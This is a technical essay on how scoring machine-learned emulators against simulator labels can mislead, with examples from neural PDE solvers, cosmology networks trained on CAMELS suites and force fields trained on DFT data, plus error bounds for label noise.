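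The emulator does better on the 4-cell wave because of its form. With only two weights, it can't reproduce the way the solver spreads each value over many cells. The form also suits the problem, since weights of 0 and 1 would give the exact answer at every wavelength. If Koehler and Thuerey had trained the emulator on the exact solution, even at a single wavelength, training would have produced those weights. Choosing the two-weight form therefore added knowledge about advection that wasn't in the labels, namely that what happens in a cell depends on conditions nearby. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term also needed outside knowledge of this kind before it could help beyond the measured range.

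The emulator's advantage over the solver shrinks if the training data include waves on which the solver is less accurate. Koehler and Thuerey trained the two-weight emulator on different sets of waves and tested it on the fifth-longest wave that fits on the grid. Its error was 0.57 times the solver's when it was trained on only the longest wave, and 0.81 times when it was trained on the longest five. The advantage was gone with the longest seven, and with the longest twenty, the emulator's error was 2.30 times the solver's.

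They found similar results for the spreading of heat, where the emulator again did better on waves shorter than those in its training data. For the Poisson equation, which describes things like electric potential, the emulator instead beat the solver mostly on waves longer than the training wave. That solver worked by iteration, which removes errors in short waves quickly, but it stopped early, which left errors in long ones. In each case, the emulator gained on the waves where the solver was least accurate.

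Tables like the one above could also show what a trained emulator has learned. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* proposes measuring how much an emulator weakens and shifts each wave, then finding where the result falls on the line from the exact solution to the training solver. In the advection example, the result would fall at the solver's end for 8-cell waves and partway towards the exact solution for 4-cell waves.

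### Experiments with neural networks

Koehler and Thuerey then replaced the two-weight emulator with neural networks of about 30,000 parameters each. They compared convolutional networks, which compute each output from nearby cells, with designs in which every cell can influence every other, such as FNOs and transformers. For advection, they trained the networks on one-step examples from 300 starting states, each containing only the longest wave that fits on a grid of 100 cells. They ran the trained networks for 50 steps and compared the outputs with the exact solution.

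When the test waves were of the same kind as the training waves, nearly all the networks became more accurate than the solver after some steps. This happened with the implicit scheme at a Courant number of 3 and with a more accurate explicit scheme at 0.9. The two-weight emulator has the same form as the explicit scheme, so it reproduces that scheme and can't be more accurate.

Koehler and Thuerey say that the networks accumulate errors more favourably than the solver, but this describes the result more than it explains it. One possible reason is that the solver's errors are all in the same direction. At a Courant number of 3, the implicit scheme shrinks the longest wave by 2.3% at every step, leaving only 31% of it after 50 steps. A network that copied the solver perfectly would shrink the wave just as much. But as the wave shrinks, it may become unlike the training examples, and a network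 that then departs from the solver's behaviour has a fair chance of moving toward the true solution.

The networks did less well on new starting states. When they were trained on the longest wave and tested on mixtures of the longest five, only the convolutional network did as well as the two-weight emulator had. Further tests suggest that the amount of freedom in the network matters more than its type. A convolutional network that used cells up to 4 away had a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps. The ratio was 0.82 with a reach of 11 cells and 3.6 with a reach of 1 cell, the latter unsurprising when the pattern moves 3 cells per step. An FNO that kept two waves reached 0.59, while one that kept twelve reached only 0.88. In all these tests the ratio was 1.0 or higher after the first step and fell later, so by Koehler and Thuerey's definitions the results look more like autoregressive superiority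 than state-space superiority.

Koehler and Thuerey also used Burgers' equation, in which the speed of each part of a pattern depends on its height. The higher parts catch up with the lower ones and form a steep front called a shock. At each time step, the solver has to iterate to find a new state that is consistent with its own speeds. The reference solver iterated until the answer stopped changing, but the coarse solver stopped after one iteration, which makes the shock travel at the wrong speed. They trained the networks on only the first two snapshots of each simulation, before any shock had formed, and then ran them past that point.

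| Network | Ratio after 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet (convolutional, with a wider view) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Plain convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet (convolutional, at several resolutions) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.11 |
| FNO | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.68 |

Four of the five networks beat the solver for at least a few steps, and two were still ahead after ten. The fifth, a transformer, was never ahead. Köhler, the paper's first author, writes in his thesis that autoregressive superiority appeared in all the architectures tested, but these figures don't support that. His explanation for the transformer's failure is that a plain transformer resembles no classical solver and so has no built-in tendency towards plausible physics. Convolutional networks resemble solvers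 that work with differences between neighbouring cells, and FNOs resemble solvers that work with waves.

The Burgers result is in effect a case of easy-to-hard generalization. One solver iteration is nearly enough while the pattern is smooth, so the training labels were fairly accurate. The largest solver errors came later, in the phase that Koehler and Thuerey left out of training. The networks extended what they had learned from good labels to states where the solver would have given bad ones. The result also resembles weak-to-strong generalization, although GPT-4 could draw on extensive earlier training to outperform its supervisor, and these small networks had only their structure.

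There are good reasons not to expect this in general. Koehler and Thuerey say that superiority depends on the equation, the solver's errors, the network, the training method, the error measure and the rollout length. It also requires a fairly bad solver. With two solver iterations per step instead of one, the UNet's best ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97. With three, the UNet never beat the solver, and with four it was 84% worse after eight steps. Koehler and Thuerey also suggest that one could search for starting states, error measures or rollout lengths that produce a ratio below 1. Such a search could help explain the effect, but it also means that a single favourable ratio is weak evidence unless the researchers chose the test in advance.

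The reference for advection was the exact solution, but for Burgers' equation it was the same solver run to convergence on the same 60 cells. A ratio below 1 for Burgers' equation therefore shows only that the network undid part of the error from stopping the iteration early. The network may be no closer to the exact solution, because the reference still has the errors of a coarse grid.

### Networks that learn a solver's artifacts

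Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024), in *What You See is Not What You Get*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They studied models in which a network replaces one unknown term of an equation and an ordinary numerical method handles the rest. Many researchers trust such models more than pure networks because most of the physics is written into them. Mohan and colleagues asked whether the network really learns the missing physical term.

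Their first test again used Burgers' equation, and the network had to learn the viscosity term, which smooths the flow. The training simulation calculated the slope of the flow with a crude first-order formula, which uses the difference between a cell and one neighbour. They built one model that used the same formula and another that used a much more accurate sixth-order formula. The models were otherwise identical and were trained on the same data, from a single simulation that started with a step of height 2.

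The model with the more accurate formula did worse. It produced large ripples even from the starting state it was trained on, and it broke down completely when the initial step was 13 high. The model with the crude formula stayed stable and captured most of the flow, though its error also grew steadily as the step got higher.

Mohan and colleagues attribute this to truncation error, the error from replacing a slope with a difference between cells. If the model and the simulation use the same formula, their truncation errors largely cancel, and the network can learn something close to the real viscosity. If the formulas differ, the network has to compensate for the difference, and it learns the simulation's truncation error as part of the physics. A first-order formula of this kind usually acts like extra viscosity equal to the flow speed times half the cell width. On their grid, a rough estimate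 of the amount the network had to compensate for is therefore 0.063 where the speed is 2, about twice the real viscosity of 0.03, and 0.31 where the speed is 10. A network that learned the right amount of extra smoothing at a speed of 2 would supply far too little at 10.

The ripples could instead come from the high-order formula, since such formulas are known to produce ripples near steep fronts. Mohan and colleagues say they checked that none of their combinations was unstable in itself, so they attribute the ripples to what the network had learned.

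Mohan and colleagues repeated the comparison with an equation for tsunami waves near the equator, which has no shocks. Here the network learned a different term and predicted the final state directly instead of step by step. The model whose formula differed from the simulation's again did worse, producing false oscillations even on the training case. They also calculated how quickly small errors would grow in each model. On the training case, the largest growth factor was about 60 for the mismatched model and about 20 for the matched one. For waves with twice the training speed, the mismatched model's factor rose to about 300. They propose using such calculations to spot an unreliable model before testing it on new cases.

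In these experiments, Mohan and colleagues trained each model on only one simulation to isolate the effect of the starting state, which also gave the network little chance to learn how viscosity should behave at other speeds. They kept the grid fixed and did not examine errors from the time steps. They also measured accuracy against their own simulations rather than a finer reference, so part of the mismatched model's measured error could in principle be a correction of the simulation's excess smoothing, though the ripples and the breakdown clearly are not.

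Mohan and colleagues suspect that the problem will be worse for large models trained on data from many solvers, but they haven't tested this on a large model. The outputs of two solvers can look identical and still contain different truncation errors. If nothing in the input reveals which solver produced an example, a model trained on squared error will tend to average the solvers' errors, and opposite errors may cancel. If the input contains traces of the solver, the model can learn each solver's errors and reproduce those of the solver whose data the input resembles. Mohan and colleagues compare these traces to adversarial attacks, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a network fail.

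Koehler and Thuerey's two-weight emulator copied the solver's error exactly at the wavelength it was trained on, and Mohan and colleagues' networks also learned the errors of their training simulation. The two papers' results differ away from the training data. Koehler and Thuerey's emulators improved on the solver in some places because their structure happened to suit the exact solution better than the solver's did. In Mohan and colleagues' mismatched models, a more accurate formula made the results worse because the network had already adapted to the errors of a cruder one. A more accurate structure therefore does not guarantee a more accurate model, and it would be hard to predict whether it will help without a finer reference.

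Koehler and Thuerey's exception also covers only numerical error. Their solver and their reference always solve the same equation, so a network that favours smooth or local behaviour can move from an inexact solution towards the exact one. A convolutional network's structure doesn't help in this way with model-form error, such as the missing draught, because it doesn't favour a bar in a draught over a bar in still air.

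## What a score against the simulator can and cannot show

A test against simulator labels compares the model's output M with the label S, but people usually want to know how close M is to the true value T. The model's true error is

M − T = (M − S) + (S − T).

The score measures only M − S, which anyone can compute. The other term, S − T, is the label error, and computing it for a particular case requires knowing T.

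For the steel bar, the label from steps of 0.125 hours was 34.4 degrees above room temperature, and the true value was 33.3. A model that predicts 33.4 and one that predicts 35.4 both miss the label by 1.0 degree, so they get the same score, even though the first prediction is 0.1 degrees too high and the second is 2.1 degrees too high.

### Averages over many cases

Average signed errors add. If measurements show that the labels are 1.1 degrees too high on average, and the model's outputs are 0.3 degrees below the labels on average, then the model's outputs are 0.8 degrees too high on average. This correction requires measuring T only for a representative sample of the test cases.

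Signed errors can cancel, however. A model that is 5 degrees too high half the time and 5 degrees too low the other half has an average error of zero. Many scores therefore use squared errors. Squaring both sides of the identity and averaging gives

average of (M − T)² = average of (M − S)² + average of (S − T)² + 2 × average of (M − S)(S − T).

The test gives the average of (M − S)², and measurements of similar cases can give an estimate of the average of (S − T)². The remaining part, the cross term, is negative if the model tends to predict below labels that are too high and above labels that are too low, and positive if it tends to do the opposite. Computing it requires M − S and S − T for the same cases, but a tester who had both could add them to get the model's true error and wouldn't need the score.

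It is still possible to put limits on the true error without the cross term. Let d be the typical distance between the model and the simulator, s the typical label error, and r the model's typical true error, where "typical" means the square root of the average square. Then

|d − s| ≤ r ≤ d + s.

This is the triangle inequality, which limits the third side of a triangle when the other two are known. If d is 0.6 degrees and s is 1.0, the model's true error is between 0.4 and 1.6. It is 0.4 if every departure from the simulator goes straight towards the true value, and 1.6 if every one goes straight away from it. If the departures are uncorrelated with the label errors, the cross term is zero and the true error is √(0.36 + 1), or about 1.17.

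If d is zero, both limits equal s, so a model with a perfect score is exactly as accurate as the simulator. The upper limit is never below s, so no score can prove that the model is more accurate than the simulator. A score can prove that the model is less accurate if d is more than twice s, because the lower limit then exceeds s.

Given these limits, simulator scores are most useful for poor models and lose their value as models get close to the simulator. With s at 1.0, label error can safely be ignored if a model's distance from the simulator falls from 10 to 5. Its true error has fallen from between 9 and 11 to between 4 and 6, so it has certainly become more accurate. But if the distance falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the range for its true error only narrows from 0.4–1.6 to 0.7–1.3, and the model may have become more accurate or less.

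A flawless model would do badly on such a test. Its distance from the simulator would be s, or 1.0 in this example, so it would rank below the model at 0.6 and far below a perfect copy of the simulator. Koehler and Thuerey warn that a benchmark whose reference data come from the solver used for training may unfairly penalise a better emulator.

### Yes-or-no questions

Some tests ask for a yes or a no, such as whether the temperature at a place will fall below freezing. Suppose that the model agrees with the simulator on a share a of the cases, and that the simulator is right on a share q. When there are only two possible answers, a model that disagrees with a wrong simulator must be right. The model is therefore wrong only where it disagrees with a right simulator or agrees with a wrong one. Its true accuracy is

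a + q − 1 + 2x,

where x is the share of cases in which the simulator is wrong and the model disagrees with it. The score doesn't reveal x. Taking the smallest and largest possible values of x shows that the true accuracy lies between

|a + q − 1| and 1 − |a − q|.

Suppose a and q are both 0.95 and the test has 1,000 cases. The simulator's label is wrong in 50 cases, and the model's prediction differs from the simulator's label in 50.

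| | Model disagrees exactly where the simulator is wrong | Model disagrees only where the simulator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the simulator gets wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Cases where the model disagrees | 50 | 50 |
| Cases the model gets wrong | 0 | 100 |
| Score against the simulator | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 90% |

Suppose a simulator mislabels 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a model scores 95% against its labels. The model could be flawless, or it could repeat all 50 of the simulator's mistakes and add 50 of its own, so its true accuracy is between 90% and 100%. If its 50 disagreements with the simulator were scattered at random, only two or three would fall on the simulator's mistakes, and its true accuracy would be about 90.5%. Without some reason to think the model corrects the simulator, the lower end of the range is the better guess.

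If a question has more than two possible answers, the upper limit on a model's true accuracy is the same. But the model can disagree with a wrong simulator and still be wrong, so its true accuracy is more likely to be near the bottom of the range.

These limits are only as accurate as the estimate of q. People usually estimate q on measured cases, and the simulator may be less reliable on the hard cases in the test. If q is 0.95 on the measured cases but 0.80 on the hard ones, then a model that agrees with the simulator on 0.95 of the hard cases has a true accuracy between 0.75 and 0.85 on them. A tester who assumed q was 0.95 would calculate a range of 0.90 to 1.00, which doesn't overlap with the correct one.

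A simulator's mistakes also cluster in close calls. If its temperature is typically off by 1°C, it will rarely be wrong about whether it is freezing when the true temperature is 10°C, but it often will be at 0.5°C. A test made up of close calls can have a much lower q than the simulator's reputation suggests.

### The effect on performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered combines three scores, so label error can distort it in several ways at once. Suppose the simulator is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. The weak supervisor agrees with the simulator on 70% of cases. The student, a strong model trained on the supervisor's answers, agrees on 80%. The ceiling, a strong model trained on the simulator's own labels, agrees on 100%. Scored against the simulator, the student recovers (80 − 70) / (100 − 70), or 33%, of the gap.

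The simulator gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong. Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 3 of those 10. If the student is right on 8 of them, it has corrected most of the simulator's mistakes, and if it is right on none, it has copied them all.

| | Agreement with the simulator | True accuracy if the student is right on 8 of the 10 | True accuracy if the student is right on none |
|---|---|---|---|
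| Weak supervisor | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| Student | 80% | 86% | 70% |
| Ceiling | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Performance gap recovered | 33% | 83% | 17% |

The measured 33% could therefore correspond to a true figure of 83% or 17%. Without the assumption about the weak supervisor, the range is even wider. If the supervisor were right on all 10 of the simulator's mistakes and the student on none, the supervisor's true accuracy would be 80% and the student's 70%, for a true figure of −100%. The trained student would then be less accurate than its supervisor, even though it scored higher against the simulator.

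Part of the problem is that a good student could be more accurate than the ceiling, which agrees with the simulator on every case and so is right on only 90%. A flawless student would agree with the simulator on 90% of cases, so it would appear to have recovered 67% of the gap. Measured by true accuracy, with the weak supervisor at 66%, it would have recovered 142%.

### When the score still ranks models correctly

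Often a tester only needs to know which of two models is better, and a score can answer that correctly even if it is wrong about how accurate each model is. It helps to write the squared score in terms of the model's true error:

average of (M − S)² = average of (M − T)² + average of (S − T)² − 2 × average of (M − T)(S − T).

The average of (S − T)² is the same for every model in the test. The last term is zero if the label errors average zero and are independent of the model's errors, so that knowing a label is too high doesn't help predict whether the model's prediction is too high. The squared score is then the model's true squared error plus a constant, so every model looks worse than it is, but the ranking is right, apart from chance variation in a small test.

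The same condition works for yes-or-no questions. If p is the model's true accuracy and the simulator's mistakes are independent of the model's, then

a = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

Agreement rises with true accuracy as long as the simulator is right more than half the time. Performance gap recovered doesn't change, because both differences in it shrink by the same factor, 2q − 1, where q is the simulator's accuracy. In the example that introduced the measure, the true scores were 60%, 75% and 90%, which gave 0.5. Against a simulator that is right on 90% of cases and makes independent mistakes, those scores would become 58%, 70% and 82%, and the result would still be 0.5.

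If the model's errors are independent of the simulator's, its score also has a limit. This simulator is right in 90% of cases, so even a flawless model would agree with it in only 90%. A score clearly above that suggests the model shares some of the simulator's mistakes. The same applies if the model's numerical answers are closer to the simulator's than the simulator's are to the true values. A tester with a good estimate of the simulator's accuracy on the test cases can check this without knowing any individual true value.

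Training on S breaks the condition because it rewards any reduction in the average of (M − S)². That reduction can come from making the model more accurate, which reduces the average of (M − T)², or from making its errors more like the simulator's, which increases the term that the formula subtracts.

Suppose the simulator's labels have a typical error of 1.0. Model A was trained on measurements, and its typical true error is 0.8, unrelated to the simulator's errors. Model B was trained on the simulator's labels. It reproduces every label error and adds unrelated errors of its own, with a typical size of 0.3. Model A's typical distance from the simulator is √(0.8² + 1²), or 1.28, while Model B's is 0.3. Model B therefore scores about four times better against the simulator, even though its true error is √(1² + 0.3²), or 1.04, which is larger than Model A's 0.8.

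Testing a model on cases held out of training prevents it from scoring well by memorizing individual labels, but it can't reveal the simulator's systematic errors, because the same simulator produced the held-out labels. Comparing only models trained on the same simulator is safer, because the ranking is correct if the models copy the simulator's errors to about the same degree. But a model that fits the labels more closely usually copies more of those errors, so the ranking becomes doubtful once the models' distances from the simulator are similar in size to the error in the labels.

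In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in chemistry as a potential "training-evaluation circularity". Force fields, which are models that predict the forces on atoms, learn from DFT calculations, and researchers mostly test them against other DFT calculations. When Mannan and colleagues compared six force fields with measurements of about 1,500 minerals, models with impressive scores on computational benchmarks often did badly. This doesn't show that errors in DFT were to blame, because the models' mistakes were also related to how well the training data covered each mineral. A comparison with measurements gives the total, M − T, but not the size of each of its two parts.

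### What a second simulator adds

If measurements aren't available, a tester might try a second simulator. When two simulators give different labels for a case, at least one of them is wrong, and the larger of the two label errors is at least half the difference. Disagreement is therefore useful evidence of error even when nobody knows which simulator is more accurate. It is harder to interpret the result when they agree, because both may be wrong in the same way.

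In principle, a second simulator could even reveal the model's true error without any measurements. Call its label S′. If the errors of M, S and S′ are all independent and average zero, then

r² = ½ × (distance from M to S)² + ½ × (distance from M to S′)² − ½ × (distance from S to S′)².

Suppose the typical error of S′ is 1.2. Model A is 1.28 from S and 1.44 from S′, and the two simulators are 1.56 apart. The formula gives 0.8 for Model A, which is correct. Model B is 0.3 from S and 1.59 from S′. The formula gives 0.3 for Model B, but its true error is 1.04. Model B violates the condition because it learned from S, and the formula treats every error Model B copied from S as accuracy.

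The second simulator shows that Model B is much closer to the simulator it learned from than to the other one. A tester can use a second simulator this way to find out whether a model depends on peculiarities of the simulator that trained it. Cosmologists have done this more systematically than most.

### Cross-tests in cosmology

Cosmologists want to infer the basic parameters of the universe from observations of matter and galaxies. These include Ωm, the share of the universe's energy density that is matter, and σ8, which describes how unevenly matter is spread out. The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations of small regions of the universe with different values of both. Researchers train a network to infer these values from a simulation's output. They know the correct values exactly because they chose them, so the network's mistakes can't come from errors in the labels. Simulator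 errors instead affect the network's input, such as a map of where the matter is.

Those errors can be large. Exploding stars and black holes blow gas out of galaxies, which changes how matter is distributed. Like clouds in a weather simulator, these processes are too small to simulate directly, and nobody knows the right formulas for their average effect. CAMELS therefore includes several families of simulations, called suites. Two of them, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, use different formulas and numerical methods.

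The earliest cross-test on maps of total mass went well. In *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level* (2021), Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues trained one network on each suite and tested both networks on both suites.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average error in Ωm | Average error in σ8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | IllustrisTNG | 3.4% | 2.4% |
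| IllustrisTNG | SIMBA | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| SIMBA | SIMBA | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| SIMBA | IllustrisTNG | 4.3% | 2.7% |

Changing suites made almost no difference. To check that gas affected the maps enough for this result to be meaningful, the researchers also trained a network on gravity-only simulations. It failed on maps from the full simulations, which shows that the uncertain processes do affect the maps. Networks trained on maps of gas temperature had already failed to transfer between the two suites, so the success depended on the kind of data.

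Ni and colleagues (2023), in *The CAMELS project*, then tried the IllustrisTNG network for mass maps on a third suite, ASTRID. It still inferred Ωm correctly, but its σ8 values were wrong, and wrong in a similar way on a fourth suite, Magneticum. No one could have predicted this by looking at the maps, because the IllustrisTNG maps resemble those from ASTRID more than those from SIMBA. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on complicated features, possibly numerical ones, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA share. If so, the successful test on SIMBA showed only that the two suites have those features in common.

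Other networks failed when tested on a second suite. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer Ωm from the properties of a single galaxy, such as its mass in stars and how fast it rotates. The networks inferred Ωm with a precision of about 10% in the suite they were trained on, but usually got it wrong in the other. The two suites produce galaxies with quite different properties, so the inputs from one are unlike anything a network trained on the other has processed. *Learning the Universe* (2024) found a similar lack of overlap in the brightness and colours of galaxies, and a network trained on SIMBA estimated Ωm poorly in every other suite.

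### Attempts to make the networks robust

An obvious remedy is to train on several suites. Ni and colleagues trained a network on gas temperature maps from both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. It did well on those two suites but less well on ASTRID, especially for σ8. It still did better on ASTRID than networks trained on either suite alone. However, *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026), a study of light absorbed by hydrogen between galaxies, reports that training on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA together had only a small effect.

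Another remedy, domain adaptation, trains a network to favor features that look alike in different simulators. *HaloFlow II* (2026) applied it to estimating the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from an image. When the training and test simulations differed, the better of two versions reduced a measure of the network's error by 31% on average and by up to 57%. But domain adaptation can only reduce the network's use of features on which the simulators differ, so the network may still rely on a feature that all of them get wrong in the same way.

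The best result came from giving the network less information. de Santi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Field-level Likelihood-free Inference with Galaxies*, trained a network on ASTRID using only the positions of galaxies and their velocities along one direction. Its average error in Ωm was 11.8% on ASTRID and between 4.0% and 13.1% on simulations from four other codes. They think ASTRID's wide variety of galaxy populations helped. They also suggest that positions and velocities must obey general physical laws, such as the conservation of matter, whatever formulas a simulator uses for stars and black holes. They had also trained networks on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, and chose ASTRID because its network transferred best, so selection may explain part of the success.

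When de Santi and colleagues added each galaxy's mass in stars to the input, the error on ASTRID, the training simulator, fell from 11.8% to 9.6%, but the errors on the other simulations rose to between 10.7% and 20.7%. The new network therefore looked better when tested on ASTRID, even though it was worse elsewhere. Some of its scores also improved on Magneticum, and de Santi and colleagues point out that with only ASTRID and Magneticum, they could have wrongly concluded that adding the masses was an improvement.

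The newest cross-test shows how much a network's score depends on the cases tested. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) built a suite with a different model of how exploding stars affect their surroundings. They took a network that others had trained on an IllustrisTNG suite and applied it, without retraining, to 201 of the new simulations. Its typical error rose from 0.035 to 0.132 for Ωm and from 0.093 to 0.124 for σ8. For both parameters, it did no better than always guessing the average.

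Most of the failure for Ωm came from 46 simulations that contained more galaxies than any in the training data. In the other 155, the typical error was 0.053, only 1.5 times the error on IllustrisTNG. The network did well on 27 further simulations that all used the suite's standard settings, so a test limited to those settings would not have revealed the failure.

The network also outputs an uncertainty with its predictions. On the 201 simulations, its errors were typically about five times that uncertainty, even with a few of the worst cases excluded. Nagamine and colleagues consider the understated uncertainty more dangerous than the inaccuracy itself, because nothing in the output indicated that the inputs were unlike the training data. An astronomer applying the network to the real sky would get a precise answer and have no correct value to compare it with.

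### Simulators that share an approximation

A failed cross-test shows that a network depends on something specific to the training simulator. A successful one shows more when the simulators differ more, and simulators with different code can be more alike than they look. Nagamine and colleagues note that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID use different methods to calculate the motion of gas but have structurally similar formulas for the winds that blow gas out of galaxies. Their developers also adjusted them to match a similar set of observations. Simulators adjusted this way tend to agree about those observations whether or not their formulas are right, so agreement there adds little evidence about cases nobody has observed.

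Subtracting one simulator's label from another's removes any error they share, so the difference reflects only the errors specific to each. For example, two programs that both leave out a draught will agree closely on how fast a steel bar cools, and both will be wrong. If the shared error is 1.0 and each simulator also has unrelated errors of its own with a typical size of 0.2, the labels will typically differ by only 0.28. Someone who assumed independent errors would conclude that each simulator was accurate to about 0.2, but the typical error of each is 1.02.

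Agreement on yes-or-no questions can be misleading in the same way. Suppose two simulators are each right on 95% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 90.5% of cases and are right on 99.7% of those. But if a shared approximation causes four-fifths of each simulator's mistakes, and those mistakes fall on the same cases, they agree on 98% of cases and are right on only 95.9% of those, hardly better than one simulator alone. Agreement well above 90.5% would therefore be a warning that the two share mistakes, provided that each really is right on 95% of the cases being tested.

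## Chemistry and materials: models trained on computed energies

Chemists can check their simulators more directly than cosmologists can, because they can measure the density of a crystal or the length of a bond. For small molecules, they can also run a much more accurate calculation and compare the results. Both kinds of check have revealed errors in density functional theory (DFT), the usual source of labels, and larger errors in some models trained on DFT labels.

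### How DFT produces an energy

A DFT calculation starts from the positions of the atomic nuclei and the number of electrons. The program guesses how the electrons are spread out, then solves a fairly simple quantum equation for each electron as if the others were only a background charge. The solutions give a new electron density, which usually differs from the guess, so the program repeats the calculation until the density stops changing. The energy is then

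E = kinetic energy + attraction between electrons and nuclei + repulsion between nuclei + average repulsion between electrons + E_xc.

The last term, the exchange-correlation energy, covers what this picture leaves out, mainly that electrons avoid each other. An exact formula for it exists and is the same for every molecule and material, but nobody knows it. Every DFT program instead uses an approximate formula, called a functional, and this approximation is the main source of model-form error in DFT labels.

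The program also calculates the force on each atom, which is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. It can get all the forces from the final density with little extra computation, so one calculation on N atoms provides one energy and 3N force components.

Chemists have hundreds of functionals to choose from. The simplest calculate E_xc at each point in space from the electron density there. Generalized gradient approximations (GGAs) also use how steeply the density changes, and meta-GGAs add a measure of the electrons' kinetic energy at that point. Computing time for all three types grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about 8 times as long. Hybrid functionals mix in a quantity calculated from the individual electrons' wavefunctions, and with them a molecule twice as large takes about 16 times as long.

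Chemists usually give energy errors in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kcal/mol changes a predicted reaction rate or binding constant by a factor of ten, and "chemical accuracy" means an error below about 1 kcal/mol. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, report average errors for several common functionals:

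| Functional | Type | Splitting small molecules into atoms (kcal/mol) | Energy barriers to reactions (kcal/mol) | Weak binding between two molecules (kcal/mol) | Bond lengths (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | GGA | 7.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| r²SCAN | meta-GGA | 3.9 | 7.0 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 3.2 | 5.1 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.008 |

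The energy errors are differences from more accurate calculations, and the bond-length errors are differences from values based on measurements, for bonds between light atoms. Typical bonds are 1 to 2 ångströms long, so the bond-length errors are around half a per cent. ωB97M-V has by far the smallest energy errors in the table, but its bond lengths are no better than those of r²SCAN, which takes less computation.

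The errors can be larger in solids. Mannan and colleagues compared measurements with stored DFT results that used PBE, a GGA common in materials science. The average density error for ten minerals was 2.5%. They also compared the shear modulus, which describes how strongly a solid resists a sideways push, for ten materials, mostly metals. The error averaged 15% and ranged from 2% for calcite to 51% for cobalt.

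An energy can also be accurate because two errors cancel. An approximate functional gives a somewhat wrong energy even for the correct electron density, and it also leads the program to a somewhat wrong density. Luise and colleagues note that some functionals have improved their energies at the expense of their densities. A chemist who checked only energies would miss the errors in the density.

### Fitting a force field

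Machine-learned force fields predict energies and forces much faster than the DFT calculations they learn from. One widely used training collection, MPtrj, has about 1.5 million structures from the Materials Project, a public database of DFT results. Newer collections, such as OMat24 for inorganic materials and OMol25 for molecules, are far larger. A force field called UMA was trained on about half a billion structures from these two collections and three others.

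Training typically minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors,

a × (predicted energy − DFT energy)² + b × average of (predicted force − DFT force)²,

where the developer chooses a and b. Most force fields calculate only an energy and obtain the forces by differentiating it, so a wrong slope in the energy shows up as a wrong force. A few predict the forces directly, which is faster, but then no single energy function need correspond to them.

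Most tests score these predictions against DFT, but users mostly want to predict properties of the material, such as its density or stiffness. In a simulation called molecular dynamics, they use the forces to move every atom forward by about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), then recalculate the forces and repeat, often hundreds of thousands of times. They then average the property over the simulation.

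*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that force errors are a poor guide to the quality of these simulations. The team trained several force fields on water, molecules and a battery material, and ran simulations of up to 2.5 million steps with them. The models ranked differently by force error than by simulation quality. A force field can be accurate on nearly every test structure and still predict an enormous force for one rare arrangement of atoms. When a simulation reaches that arrangement, the atoms fly apart. Emulators that run on their own output can fail in the same way.

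### Tests against measured minerals

Mannan and colleagues' benchmark, UniFFBench, tests such simulations against experiments. It has 1,343 minerals with structures measured mostly under ordinary conditions, 75 measured at extreme temperatures or pressures, and 50 in which different elements occupy some crystal positions at random. A separate set of 100 includes stiffness measurements. The minerals contain up to 23 elements, while structures in MPtrj contain at most 9.

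For the first three groups, the researchers started each simulation from the measured crystal structure, usually with 100 to 200 atoms, at the temperature and pressure of the measurement. They let the crystal settle for 50,000 steps, ran the simulation for another 50,000, and compared the crystal's average density and dimensions with the measured values. They counted a simulation as a failure if it broke down or ended with an error above 100%.

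The stiffness tests measured how the stress changed when each crystal was stretched or sheared by up to 0.01%. The elastic constant C11 describes resistance to stretching along one axis, and C44 describes resistance to one kind of shearing.

| Force field | Simulations completed | Average error in C11 | Average error in C44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orb | 100% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| MatterSim | 100% | 16.0% | 29.9% |
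| SevenNet | 97.4% | 22.5% | 40.0% |
| MACE | 83.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| M3GNet | 7.0% | none usable | none usable |
| CHGNet | 5.8% | none usable | none usable |

Completing a simulation doesn't imply accuracy. Orb never failed, but its C44 values were useless. Mannan and colleagues suspect this is because Orb predicts forces directly. Stiffness depends on how quickly forces change as atoms move, which is the second derivative of the energy and is never checked during training. CHGNet and M3GNet failed because their energy curves at short distances were hundreds of times rougher than a standard smooth curve, so the forces changed abruptly as atoms approached each other.

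The four force fields that completed most of their simulations had average density errors of about 10% or less. None of the models met the 2–3% error that Mannan and colleagues consider acceptable for practical work. Errors were typically two to three times larger for crystals with randomly occupied positions than for crystals under ordinary conditions. The test was lenient because the density averages left out failed simulations and every simulation started from the correct structure, so a force field only had to keep the crystal close to it.

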